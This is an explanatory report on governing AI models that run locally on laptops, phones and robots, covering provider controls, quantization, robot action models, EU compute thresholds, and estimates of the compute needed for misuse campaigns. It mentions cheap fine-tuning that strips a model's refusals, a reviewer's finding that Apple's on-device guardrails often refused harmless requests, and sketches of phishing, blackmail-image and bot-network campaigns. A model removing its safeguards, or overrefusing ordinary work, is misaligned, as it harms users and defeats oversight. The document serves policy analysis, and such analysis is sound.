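# Overseeing AI models that run on local devices and robots and can act

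## What changes when a model runs on the device and can act

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Until recently, nearly everyone who used a capable model used a *hosted model*, which runs on someone else's computers. The user typed into a web page or an app, the text went to a data centre, and an answer came back. A *local model* runs on the user's own laptop or phone, or inside a robot. Some local models are *open-weight*, meaning the developer has published the weights and anyone may download, run and modify them. Others are built into a product, and the owner can use them but can't access their weights.

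Models can now also act. A model connected to a file system, a mail account or a web browser becomes an *agent*. It issues a command, receives the result, then issues the next command, and continues until the task is finished or something breaks. In a robot, the commands go to motors, and this is called *embodied AI*. The *action interface* is where a model's output becomes a command to software, an account or a motor.

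Overseeing such a system means finding out what it does, limiting it, stopping it when it goes wrong, and repairing or removing it. One company can do most of this for a hosted model, but when a model runs locally and can act, the work is divided among developers, device makers, people who modify models and people who use them. Some of these tasks may have nobody responsible for them.

### How a provider oversees a hosted model

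Every request to a hosted model and every answer from it passes through the provider's machines. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of what happens to AI policy when models run outside the data centre, describes providers as points of control that can monitor use, enforce restrictions and set prices.

A provider that hosts a model can control its use in several ways. Users need an account, which the provider can close. Filters can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The provider can keep logs and search them for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. If someone discovers a flaw, the provider can update the model once for every user, or switch it off if the flaw is bad enough.

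Providers do much of this oversight through user accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and Anthropic had counted 1.45 million for the previous half-year. In April 2026 the company also began asking some users for proof of identity, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The ban counts don't measure how many banned users came back under another name or how much harm the bans prevented. They do show that a provider can cut off millions of users, which nobody can do to people who run a downloaded model.

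### Three cases, and what each one keeps

"Local" covers very different arrangements, and three of them mark out most of the range.

One case is an open-weight agent on a laptop. The user downloads a model, installs agent software, and gives the agent access to files, a terminal and perhaps a mail account.

Another case is a locked assistant on a phone. Apple now includes two language models in the operating system, with 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, that run on its devices. The owner cannot ordinarily swap the model or remove its filters.

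The remaining case is a robot with a model on board. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device will serve as the example: it runs on the robot without a network, but Google keeps the weights closed. (A robot that runs an open-weight model is closer to the laptop, with motors attached.)

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight agent on a laptop | Locked assistant on a phone | Closed model on board a robot |
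|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account the provider can close | Yes | None needed | Weak: the model comes with the phone | For access and fine-tuning; the copy on board runs offline |
| Filters | On the provider's servers | Only what the user installs | On the phone itself | Up to whoever builds the robot; text filters have little to work on |
| Logs | With the provider | On the user's disk, if anywhere | Mostly stay on the phone | On the robot, and with the maker if the robot sends data back |
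| Updates | One change reaches everyone | The user decides | With the operating system | Robot by robot |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches it off | Copies remain | Possible by update, once the phone connects | The maker can end supply and support; the copy on board may go on running |

A model running on a phone can keep more of its safeguards than one might expect. Apple writes that it trains guardrail models for particular languages and has native speakers attack the system before release. But an on-device filter isn't necessarily a good one. In MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts*, a reviewer of Apple's 2025 models complained that the guardrails frequently refused requests that merely contained the names of Apple products.

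Hosting a model also doesn't guarantee that the provider has logs of its use. Apple sends harder requests to models on servers, and the most demanding ones to machines in Google's cloud. Apple promises that this design never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. A provider can choose to see less of how its model is used, to protect privacy, and still be able to update or withdraw the model.

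### Many "local agents" call a hosted model

Agent software can run locally even when the model behind it doesn't. In Hermes Agent, which a reviewer installed for Tom's Guide's *Ditch the data center*, the model runs on the laptop only after the user chooses "local" in the provider settings. OpenClaw, another widely used program, can use a local or a hosted model. Its user guide, *Local models*, includes a ready-made configuration that uses a hosted model by default and switches to a local one on any turn when the hosted provider returns an error.

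The same guide warns that local models lack the safety filters of hosted providers, so with this configuration a single task can begin under a provider's filters and end without them. The agent would still work with the network cable unplugged, so an owner who tried that test might wrongly conclude that nothing had ever left the machine. To find out, the owner has to check the settings or a record of which model handled each turn.

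Apple similarly divides work between models on the phone and models on its servers. It assigns "agentic tool use" to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, so as an Apple assistant takes more actions, the model doing the work is less likely to be on the phone.

When a laptop agent calls a hosted model, the provider still sees the requests and can close the account or refuse to produce a command, such as one that deletes a folder. But the commands run on the laptop, so closing the account after a folder has been deleted doesn't restore it.

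### What fits on a laptop

A parameter is one of the numbers in the model's file. Models have billions of them, and the memory they need follows from a short sum:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 60 GB of memory, which is more than most laptops have. *Quantization* stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, each number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small blocks, keeps one scaling factor per block, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of the 16 scaled values. The model now needs 15 GB, which fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. For that reason, models under about 30 billion parameters count as *small* here. Phone models can use even fewer bits. AppleInsider reported that Apple stored its 3-billion-parameter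 phone model of 2025 at 2 bits per parameter, which comes to 0.75 GB.

Actual memory use is higher than the sum because the scaling factors also take up space and the model needs working memory for the text it is processing. For an agent, that text includes the descriptions of its tools, everything it has done so far and every result it has received. The University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* lists 1.4 GB of working memory for a 27-billion-parameter model with 4,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and 11.2 GB with 32,000. According to Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, a newer 31-billion-parameter model takes 17 to 20 GB at 4 bits, and 37 to 40 GB when its full context is in use. A laptop that can answer a short question may therefore run out of memory in the middle of a long agent task.

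Rounding also reduces quality somewhat. Google, which publishes the Gemma models, advises that lower precision generally means less capability but may be sufficient for a given task. A developer's tests at 16 bits can't show how much of a model's safety behaviour remains after rounding.

In *distillation*, a developer has a large model produce many answers and trains a small model on them. Sokhansanj gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the output of its large R1 model to fine-tune small versions of Llama and Qwen that run on ordinary machines. Apple's current models, including the ones on the phone, are distilled from larger, unspecified Google Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. The expensive training still happens in a data centre, but a fair part of the resulting capability can then move to a device that no one would think of inspecting.

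*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new data. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own forms, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the model's weights are open, neither needs permission. The developer of a closed model can also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends in data and gets back a changed model without handling the weights. Google does this for its on-board robot model, and because the training data has to go through Google, the company has a chance to intervene.

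### From an instruction to an action

On a laptop, the action interface is ordinary code. The agent software gives the model a list of tool names and the arguments each tool takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, which the software carries out. Small models often get the format wrong, and the software then has to determine whether a piece of text was a command. OpenClaw turns certain bracketed text into a tool call only if the name exactly matches a tool available in that turn. It leaves other text that looks like a call as text and logs a warning. A more lenient rule would make small models look more capable, but it would also let the software take actions that no one had clearly asked for.

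In a robot, the usual model is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. It takes images and an instruction and puts out movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works in the field, write the job as

π(A | o), where o = [images, instruction, robot state] and A = [a₁, a₂, …, a_H].

The model takes in the camera images, the person's request and the current joint positions, and produces the next H actions, which together are called a *chunk*.

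Chen, Srikanth and colleagues give a concrete version in *CLIFT* (2026). They ran Gemini Robotics On-Device on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and one of their tasks was to steady a cup carrier with one hand and insert a bottle with the other. One pass goes roughly like this:

1. Two cameras in the head each take a picture. The robot also reports its own joint positions.
2. The VLA receives pictures, joint positions and the written instruction. In models of this type an image encoder cuts each picture into patches and converts the patches into lists of numbers, so that the network can process them along with the words.
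3. The VLA puts out a chunk covering the next 1.6 seconds: target angles for the arms and hands, and a walking speed and direction for the lower body.
4. A second, separately trained controller turns those targets into commands for every joint, while keeping the robot upright.
5. When the chunk has run out, the cameras supply new pictures and the cycle starts again.

VLAs do the third step in different ways. Early ones such as RT-2 generated movements as text tokens, one number at a time, which is slow. Many newer ones start from random numbers and refine the whole chunk over several steps until it forms a smooth motion.

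A person's hand that enters the scene 0.2 seconds after the camera takes the picture doesn't affect the VLA's output for another 1.4 seconds. A chunk is a table of joint angles, so a filter that looks for dangerous words can't screen it. Chen and colleagues point out that the same chunk can have different results depending on the delay, how well the joints track their targets, and what the robot's hand touches. To know whether a movement is safe, a supervisor therefore has to know the robot and the room as well as the model.

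The term "on board" needs the same caution as "local agent". In the survey by Kadam and Parsa, every model whose authors name the hardware runs on a desktop or data-centre processor, or in the cloud. Processors small enough to fit inside a robot appear only where the work is split between a large model on a remote machine and a light one on the robot. The survey leaves out systems whose makers publish no method, so commercial robots may be ahead of this. Google's current system can also be split. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that breaks up the task and commands the action models that move the robot. Google supplies the planner as an online service, so some of the controls on a hosted model still apply while such a robot is connected.

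### Why people want local models

Privacy is the reason people give most often for running a model locally. Sokhansanj mentions hospitals that use a local model to remove names from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that confidential material in a provider's logs could lose its legal protection. A company also can't later discontinue, reprice or restrict a local model.

Local models are also useful in places without a reliable connection. *Why the future of AI is also local* (UNDP, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that 83 percent of people in cities used the internet, compared with 48 percent in rural areas. A farmer who wants to identify a crop disease needs the answer in the field. Running a model locally can also save money, because charges for many small requests to a hosted model add up, although a machine with enough memory is expensive to buy.

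Running a model on the device shortens delays for some uses and lengthens them for others. The reviewer at Tom's Guide estimated three to four minutes for his laptop to go through a 50-page document and compare it with his calendar, against 30 to 60 seconds for a hosted model. Robots need many small answers quickly, but even for them a good local network adds little delay. Kadam and Parsa list a robot model, π₀, that needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on board and 86 over Wi-Fi. The stronger argument for running a model on board is probably that the robot can carry on when the connection drops.

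These benefits and the loss of outside control have largely the same cause. No provider sees the documents people give a model running on their own device, which keeps both a lawyer's and a fraudster's documents private.

### How far they had come by late 2026

Late in 2026 one developer ran three sizes of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, on a MacBook with 36 GB of memory, each quantized to 4 bits. The smallest, a 4.6 GB file, answered all 14 questions about tool use correctly, including those where the right choice was to use no tool. It completed three of six short multi-step agent tasks, or five when allowed to write private notes before answering. The largest model did worse at writing small programs when it used such notes, getting 5 of 10 right instead of all 10.

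In one failure, the middle-sized model was asked about a software project whose owner was named in the question, and it sent a correctly formatted request with a different owner. Software that checks only the format would pass such a request. The test covered one machine and a small set of tasks, so the scores are rough, but they suggest that a laptop model can now choose a tool and is less reliable at getting every detail right over many steps.

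Hardware requirements have dropped too. In May 2026 the OpenClaw guide recommended at least two fully equipped Mac Studios, or about $30,000 of equipment. The smallest setup in the later version starts at 8 GB of memory. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was for comfortable use and the second is a minimum with no guarantee of speed. Still, the guide now helps users install a model on an ordinary machine, which it used to discourage.

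Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a model for robots, to selected testers on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), compares it with the first version on robots that were in neither model's training data until the final stage. With the most training data, the new model's success rate was 53.3 percent on the small SO101 arm, compared with 6.7 percent for the first version, and 75.6 percent on the Dexmate robot, compared with 33.3 percent.

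That is a large gain in about a year, but a robot that fails one time in four isn't ready to work unsupervised in a kitchen. The card lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as weak spots. Google evaluated the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place, and excluded the risks of moving platforms and whole-body control from the card. It advises builders to add other layers, including a reasoning model that judges whether an instruction is safe. Google's own reasoning model is the online service described above, so a robot working offline would have to do without that layer or use a substitute.

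### Access, iteration and irreversible actions

The most obvious change is weaker access control. The publisher of an open-weight model chooses its training and licence, but can't close a user's account or search usage logs once the model has been downloaded. Sokhansanj notes that outsiders can't monitor local use without breaking into the machine, and concedes that this is also why there is little direct evidence of misuse. Most estimates of the danger apply findings from hosted models to local ones. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of widespread harm either.

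Developers can now iterate on robot models faster, and more people can do it. Chen and colleagues began with two hours of human demonstrations per task. They let the robot try each task 100 times, scored the attempts and sent the scored data to Google's fine-tuning service, which returned a new model. After two such rounds, the success rate was close to 100 percent, and the robot had picked up behaviours that no one had demonstrated. Earlier tests of the base model could not have covered these new models, which controlled a humanoid robot. Developers document their work with similar haste. NVIDIA described the first of its GR00T N1 robot models in a paper but the next three only in release notes, so Kadam and Parsa could not check the data and evaluations for those three to the same standard.

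Some actions can't be undone. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person usually still has to act on it and may decide not to. An agent with a terminal and a mail account can act without a person's decision unless someone builds in that step. NVIDIA's setup instructions for local agents list the exposure of personal files first among the main risks, and no update to the model can recall a file that has reached a stranger's inbox. A robot can drop a plate or close its hand on a finger within a single action chunk, so any safeguard against this has to be on the device already and work before the movement is finished.

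## Deciding which models and systems need oversight

No authority can examine every model on every laptop, so lawmakers have to decide which ones their rules cover. Several have used *training compute*, the number of calculations a developer spends on making a model. A legal limit on this number is called a *compute threshold*. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before the model has done anything. But training compute leaves out much of what matters about a model that runs on a device and can act, and the other possible tests also have gaps.

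### Counting the calculations

Legal texts give compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, two numbers are enough for a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. That makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds 4. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

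Take a model with 30 billion parameters, about the limit for a laptop. If its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for models begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times as much. To reach that threshold with a 30-billion-parameter model, the developer would need to train it on about 56 trillion tokens. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 560 trillion tokens. In practice, models small enough to run on a laptop stay below all three thresholds.

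Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use by multiplying processor-hours by processor speed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two of the official EU examples. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, matching the formula. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained using 370,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model took almost nine times as much compute, and only it exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

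### What the EU counts as a general-purpose model

That lower threshold is for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. The 30-billion-parameter laptop model was trained with 27 times that much compute.

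The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its draft had proposed 10²², according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10²³, all research models from non-commercial groups, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had counted at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

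The Act places the duties on the model's *provider*, meaning whoever puts it on the EU market under their own name, as a service or a download. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having *systemic risk* unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

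Both thresholds have exceptions. The Commission excludes a model that can only transcribe speech from the general-purpose rules, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A model below 10²³ may exceptionally count if it is general enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

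A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. In its *Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the laptop model's 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a capability that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, which was above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority. A lower threshold would help for a while, but at this rate it would become outdated almost as quickly.

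### Modified, distilled and open-source models

The models people run at home are often published models that someone else has modified. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the changes.

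Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests would take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula. A third of the original compute is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, 500,000 times as much. Quantization in its usual form involves no training, so it also falls far below a third of the original compute. Modifiers who don't know the original figure use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that while the guidelines were in draft, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, assumed that no modification had yet reached the higher of these two figures.

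The European Commission set a high threshold for treating a developer who modifies a model as its provider, so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. That is reasonable for a clinic that trains a model on its own forms. But the threshold is based on how much effort the modification takes, and removing a safeguard takes so little that a developer can do it without taking on those duties.

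Distilled models are harder to classify. The compute a large model uses to generate the training data counts towards the small model's total. A large model with 500 billion active parameters that generates a trillion tokens adds about 10²⁴ FLOP. However, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the developer can leave this compute out if someone else has already published the data. Two small models with identical training can therefore have totals that differ by 10²⁴ FLOP. The law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), interprets the guidelines as also treating smaller variants of a qualifying larger model as general-purpose models, which would reduce the problem.

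The Act partly exempts developers of open-source models. They don't have to write documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, the developer can't charge for access, and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use or a cap on the number of users disqualifies the model, so an open-weight model may not count as open source under the Act. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

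### Is a robot model a general-purpose model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs only joint angles produces none of the output types listed in the Commission's rule of thumb, so it falls outside the rule at 10²³ FLOP of training compute and would still fall outside it at 10²⁶.

The nearest official examples are a model that plays only chess or video games and one that predicts only weather or physical systems, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission places both outside the general-purpose rules because they don't generate language, or images or video from text, and because they do only a narrow set of tasks. The first reason also applies to a movement-only VLA. The second applies less clearly, because developers now build VLAs to handle many objects and adapt to unfamiliar robots. The Act's definition depends on whether a model "displays significant generality" and performs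 many distinct tasks competently. Lawyers could argue over whether folding a shirt and plugging in a cable are distinct tasks or a single task of moving things by hand. A model that fails one attempt in four also may not count as competent at any of its tasks.

For now, a movement-only VLA probably isn't a general-purpose model. But a VLA that outputs its movements as text tokens, as the early RT-2 did, may still be able to write ordinary sentences, and could then meet the rule of thumb. A model that does the same job with a separate movement generator would not.

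A robotics company may also start from a vision-language model that does qualify. The model's developer then has a provider's duties, and the robotics company has them only if it passes the one-third mark. Either way, the robot is still a machine under product law, which doesn't depend on how its model produces output.

### How fast capability reaches small models

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes the most detailed case that compute thresholds miss local models. Puri, who works at the American research institute RAND, collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each score was the model's average on six tests, which covered instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and specialist knowledge.

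For each date, Puri took all the models with an average score above a given level and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. Using this instead of the smallest model's size keeps one outlier from setting the trend. The size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

The paper appeared in January 2026, but its data are older. Puri gives no download date, but the web sources list access dates of May 2025 and the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent, so the year in question probably ended around spring 2025. The model dates are also approximate, because Puri used the day a developer first uploaded a configuration file and so counted any later improvement as if it existed on that day. Developers also tune models for well-known benchmarks, and Puri concedes that a high score doesn't prove a model is useful.

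Other measurements show a similar trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, though cheaper hardware and competition explain part of the drop. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Open models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before, and the latest gap was 7 months. Epoch AI adds that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The comparison is from 2025, and both the frontier models and the small open ones have changed since. If the lag is still roughly the same, a rule that covers only the most advanced models provides about a year before models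 with similar benchmark scores can run on a gaming computer, with no provider involved.

### What a harmful campaign would need

Puri then asked how much compute someone would need to cause harm with models under 30 billion parameters, and simulated four campaigns based on real cases:

- Fraudulent emails to the roughly 1,000 employees of a company, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment maker Ubiquiti over $46 million.
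- About 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail.
- A telephone scam in a cloned voice, where software has to understand the victim and answer within one or two seconds.
- A network of 13,000 false accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.

For each one, Puri measured how many calculations an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre processor, needs to produce an email, an image or a stretch of speech. Puri then varied the model size, the number of messages and the time available over many random runs, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for work the simulation left out and for more efficient software. Most of each range was still within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, covered the full ranges.

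This shows that the hardware is no obstacle, but Puri says it is not fully proven that models this small can deceive people. There is some evidence that they can. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed political opinions more than a human control group did.

Puri's last comparison concerns the obvious remedy, which is to lower the thresholds. Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary uses of AI and concluded that every one of them exceeds all the harm campaigns. Lower limits would then catch legitimate users first. The estimates are in TFLOP, or trillions of operations:

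| Ordinary use | Compute in Puri's estimate (TFLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation system once | 10⁶ to 10⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of driving | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for 8 hours | 10² to 10³ |
| Transcribing calls in a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10¹ to 10² |

The conclusion looks too strong for these numbers. Running a language model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The simulated Brexit campaign consists of 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. That takes between 10⁴ and 6 × 10⁵ TFLOP, which is well above the last two rows and overlaps the two before them. The email row also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails by 100 tokens and gets 800,000,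 but the product is 10 million. Correcting this raises the row to about 10⁴ TFLOP, which only just reaches the bottom of the campaign's range.

Harmful and ordinary uses still take similar amounts of compute, so no compute limit can separate them. This weaker conclusion is enough for the policy argument. However, the estimates cover compute for running models, whereas the EU, California and New York count compute for training them. Lowering the training threshold wouldn't stop a protein laboratory from running its software or a fraudster from using a model they had already downloaded. It would bring in more developers, most of them harmless.

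Puri agrees that limits on compute keep attacks small when more compute means more harm, as with drone swarms and mass surveillance. But the Brexit campaign needed at most about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 17 million times higher.

### What doesn't compress

Small models are catching up in skills but not in stored facts, a distinction Li (2026) draws in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A skill such as reasoning or following instructions is a procedure, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters. An obscure fact, like the year someone founded a particular museum, doesn't follow from anything else, so the model has to store it. Earlier research estimated that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and a founding year alone takes about 9 bits.

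Li used a language model and public databases to write 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, then tested models of many sizes on them. If models' factual knowledge could be compressed as well as their skills, newer models should beat older ones of the same size by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and when the test is used to estimate a model's size, it can be off by a factor of three. But the difference between the expected and measured gains is large enough that the finding would hold even with considerable error.

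A model's size is some indication of how dangerous it is, because a small model working alone is less likely to supply the rare detail that a complicated crime depends on. This protection weakens when the model can search the web or a folder of documents, because it doesn't need to have memorised the detail. Any judgement of an agent's capability should therefore include its tools.

Whether small models will eventually reach the frontier is in dispute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows about 3.6 times a year. Better hardware (1.4 times a year) and better methods (2.8 times) help both. If prediction error falls with compute C as A × C^(−α), the gap after t years is

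gap = A × (3.9ᵗ × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute both start with, and 3.9 and 14 are the yearly growth rates with and without the fixed budget. Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap widens at first, peaks after a little over three years with the authors' value of α = 0.155, and then closes. Their own data are mixed. Among models at a fixed low price the gap on one benchmark did narrow, but among models of a fixed size it stayed constant or grew.

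*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three of those researchers, found that whether models on a fixed budget catch up with the leaders depends on the measure. They eventually catch up on any scale with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, because the leaders cannot score above it. On many scales without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete or the rate at which errors become rarer, the leaders keep their advantage.

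Two models can look close in accuracy per step but far apart in how often they complete a whole task. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of steps right, the other gets 99 percent, and any wrong step ruins the task. They differ by nine percentage points on a single step, but on a 20-step task the first succeeds 12 percent of the time and the second 82 percent.

For local models, this suggests distinguishing between types of harm. A fraudulent email only needs to be convincing enough, and more skill adds little after that, so small models will probably match the newest hosted models at writing one, if they don't already. Breaking into a well-defended network means competing with defenders whose tools also improve, so the newest hosted models may stay ahead there. A lawmaker who worries mainly about harms like network intrusion has a reason to keep a high compute threshold, though it does little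 about harms like email fraud.

### Four tests on three cases

Compute is one of four criteria that a lawmaker, a company or a careful owner could use to decide what needs oversight. *Measured capability* is how well a model performs in tests. *Intended use* is the purpose for which a supplier provides the system. *Authority to act* is what the system can do once connected: how far it reaches into files, accounts and physical spaces, how much force it can apply, how fast it acts compared with a person who might step in, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

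EU law relies on the first three to different degrees and gives the fourth only a small role. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists autonomy, access to tools and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can influence a model's systemic risk.

Each test goes wrong somewhere in the three recurring cases:

| Test | Open-weight agent on a laptop | Locked assistant on a phone | Robot with a model on board |
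|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Same result with or without a mail account attached | Counts the phone's model apart from the server models it works with | Movement-only output falls outside the EU's rule of thumb |
| Measured capability | Scores for the bare model miss what search and tools add | Scores for the phone's model miss what servers add | A clumsy model scores low and may be more dangerous |
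| Intended use | No single purpose, whatever the owner does with it | A general assistant can look harmless on paper | Follows the maker's stated purpose, which a buyer may ignore |
| Authority to act | Misses harmful text that a person sends by hand | Looks modest on one phone; misses the same fault on millions | The result changes with every robot body and workplace |

By the compute formula, Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model would need more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a fair reason to exempt the model from the duties for systemic risk, but the calculation is of little use for judging an assistant that can pass a hard request to a much larger model.

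Measured capability is a closer guide to danger than compute, and Puri recommends using it alongside compute, with tests for abilities such as deception. Puri also notes that tests go out of date and that a dishonest developer can train a model to do badly on them. The AI Office judged benchmarks "too immature" to classify general-purpose models when it drafted its guidelines. With robots, low capability can itself be dangerous, so a regulator who looked only at models above some success rate would miss a model that often drops things.

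A system's intended use decides whether it counts as *high-risk* under the AI Act, a separate category from systemic risk. In draft guidelines of May 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, the Commission said the provider must assess the purpose before the system goes on sale. A system stays in the category even if a human supervises it. Several agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't avoid the high-risk duties by splitting it up. Those duties start in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for safety components of products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

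The test works well for a product with a single use, but badly for the laptop, where an owner may ask an agent to rank job applications even though the model's developer never meant it for recruitment. The test also misses criminal uses, because product descriptions won't mention them.

Authority to act is the only one of the four criteria that gives a different result once an owner connects a mail account. It also rightly distinguishes between a robot model on a small tabletop arm and the same model on a machine that can break a wrist. But it misses harm that needs no authority. In three of Puri's four campaigns, the model only has to produce emails, images or posts, all of which a person could send.

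The tests also require work from different people. A developer can count compute and measure capability once, before release, but authority depends on whoever installs the system and can change in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to base developers' obligations on compute and capability, and to use authority to decide how closely anyone should supervise a particular installation. Agent software already lists the tools it offers the model, so its maker could have it warn the owner when a new permission allows an irreversible action. A robot's maker would have to repeat the assessment for each new arm, gripper or room.

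## Testing the compressed and modified versions people run

Developers usually test a model before release, at 16 bits per parameter and without access to a real email account. The copy on a laptop is typically a 4-bit file made by a third party, perhaps from a version that someone else had fine-tuned. A *build* is one such finished file, and its *parent* is the model it came from. People who make builds tend to check that the builds still answer well, but assume that they still refuse what the parent refused. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, that assumption was often roughly true and sometimes badly wrong, and neither a build's name nor its general quality reliably predicted whether it held.

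### What rounding does to refusals

Safety training makes a model refuse certain requests, so testers usually send it harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. Rounding can change that count because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses. When a model is almost as likely to comply as to refuse, a tiny change in the arithmetic can change those words, and the rest of the reply follows from them.

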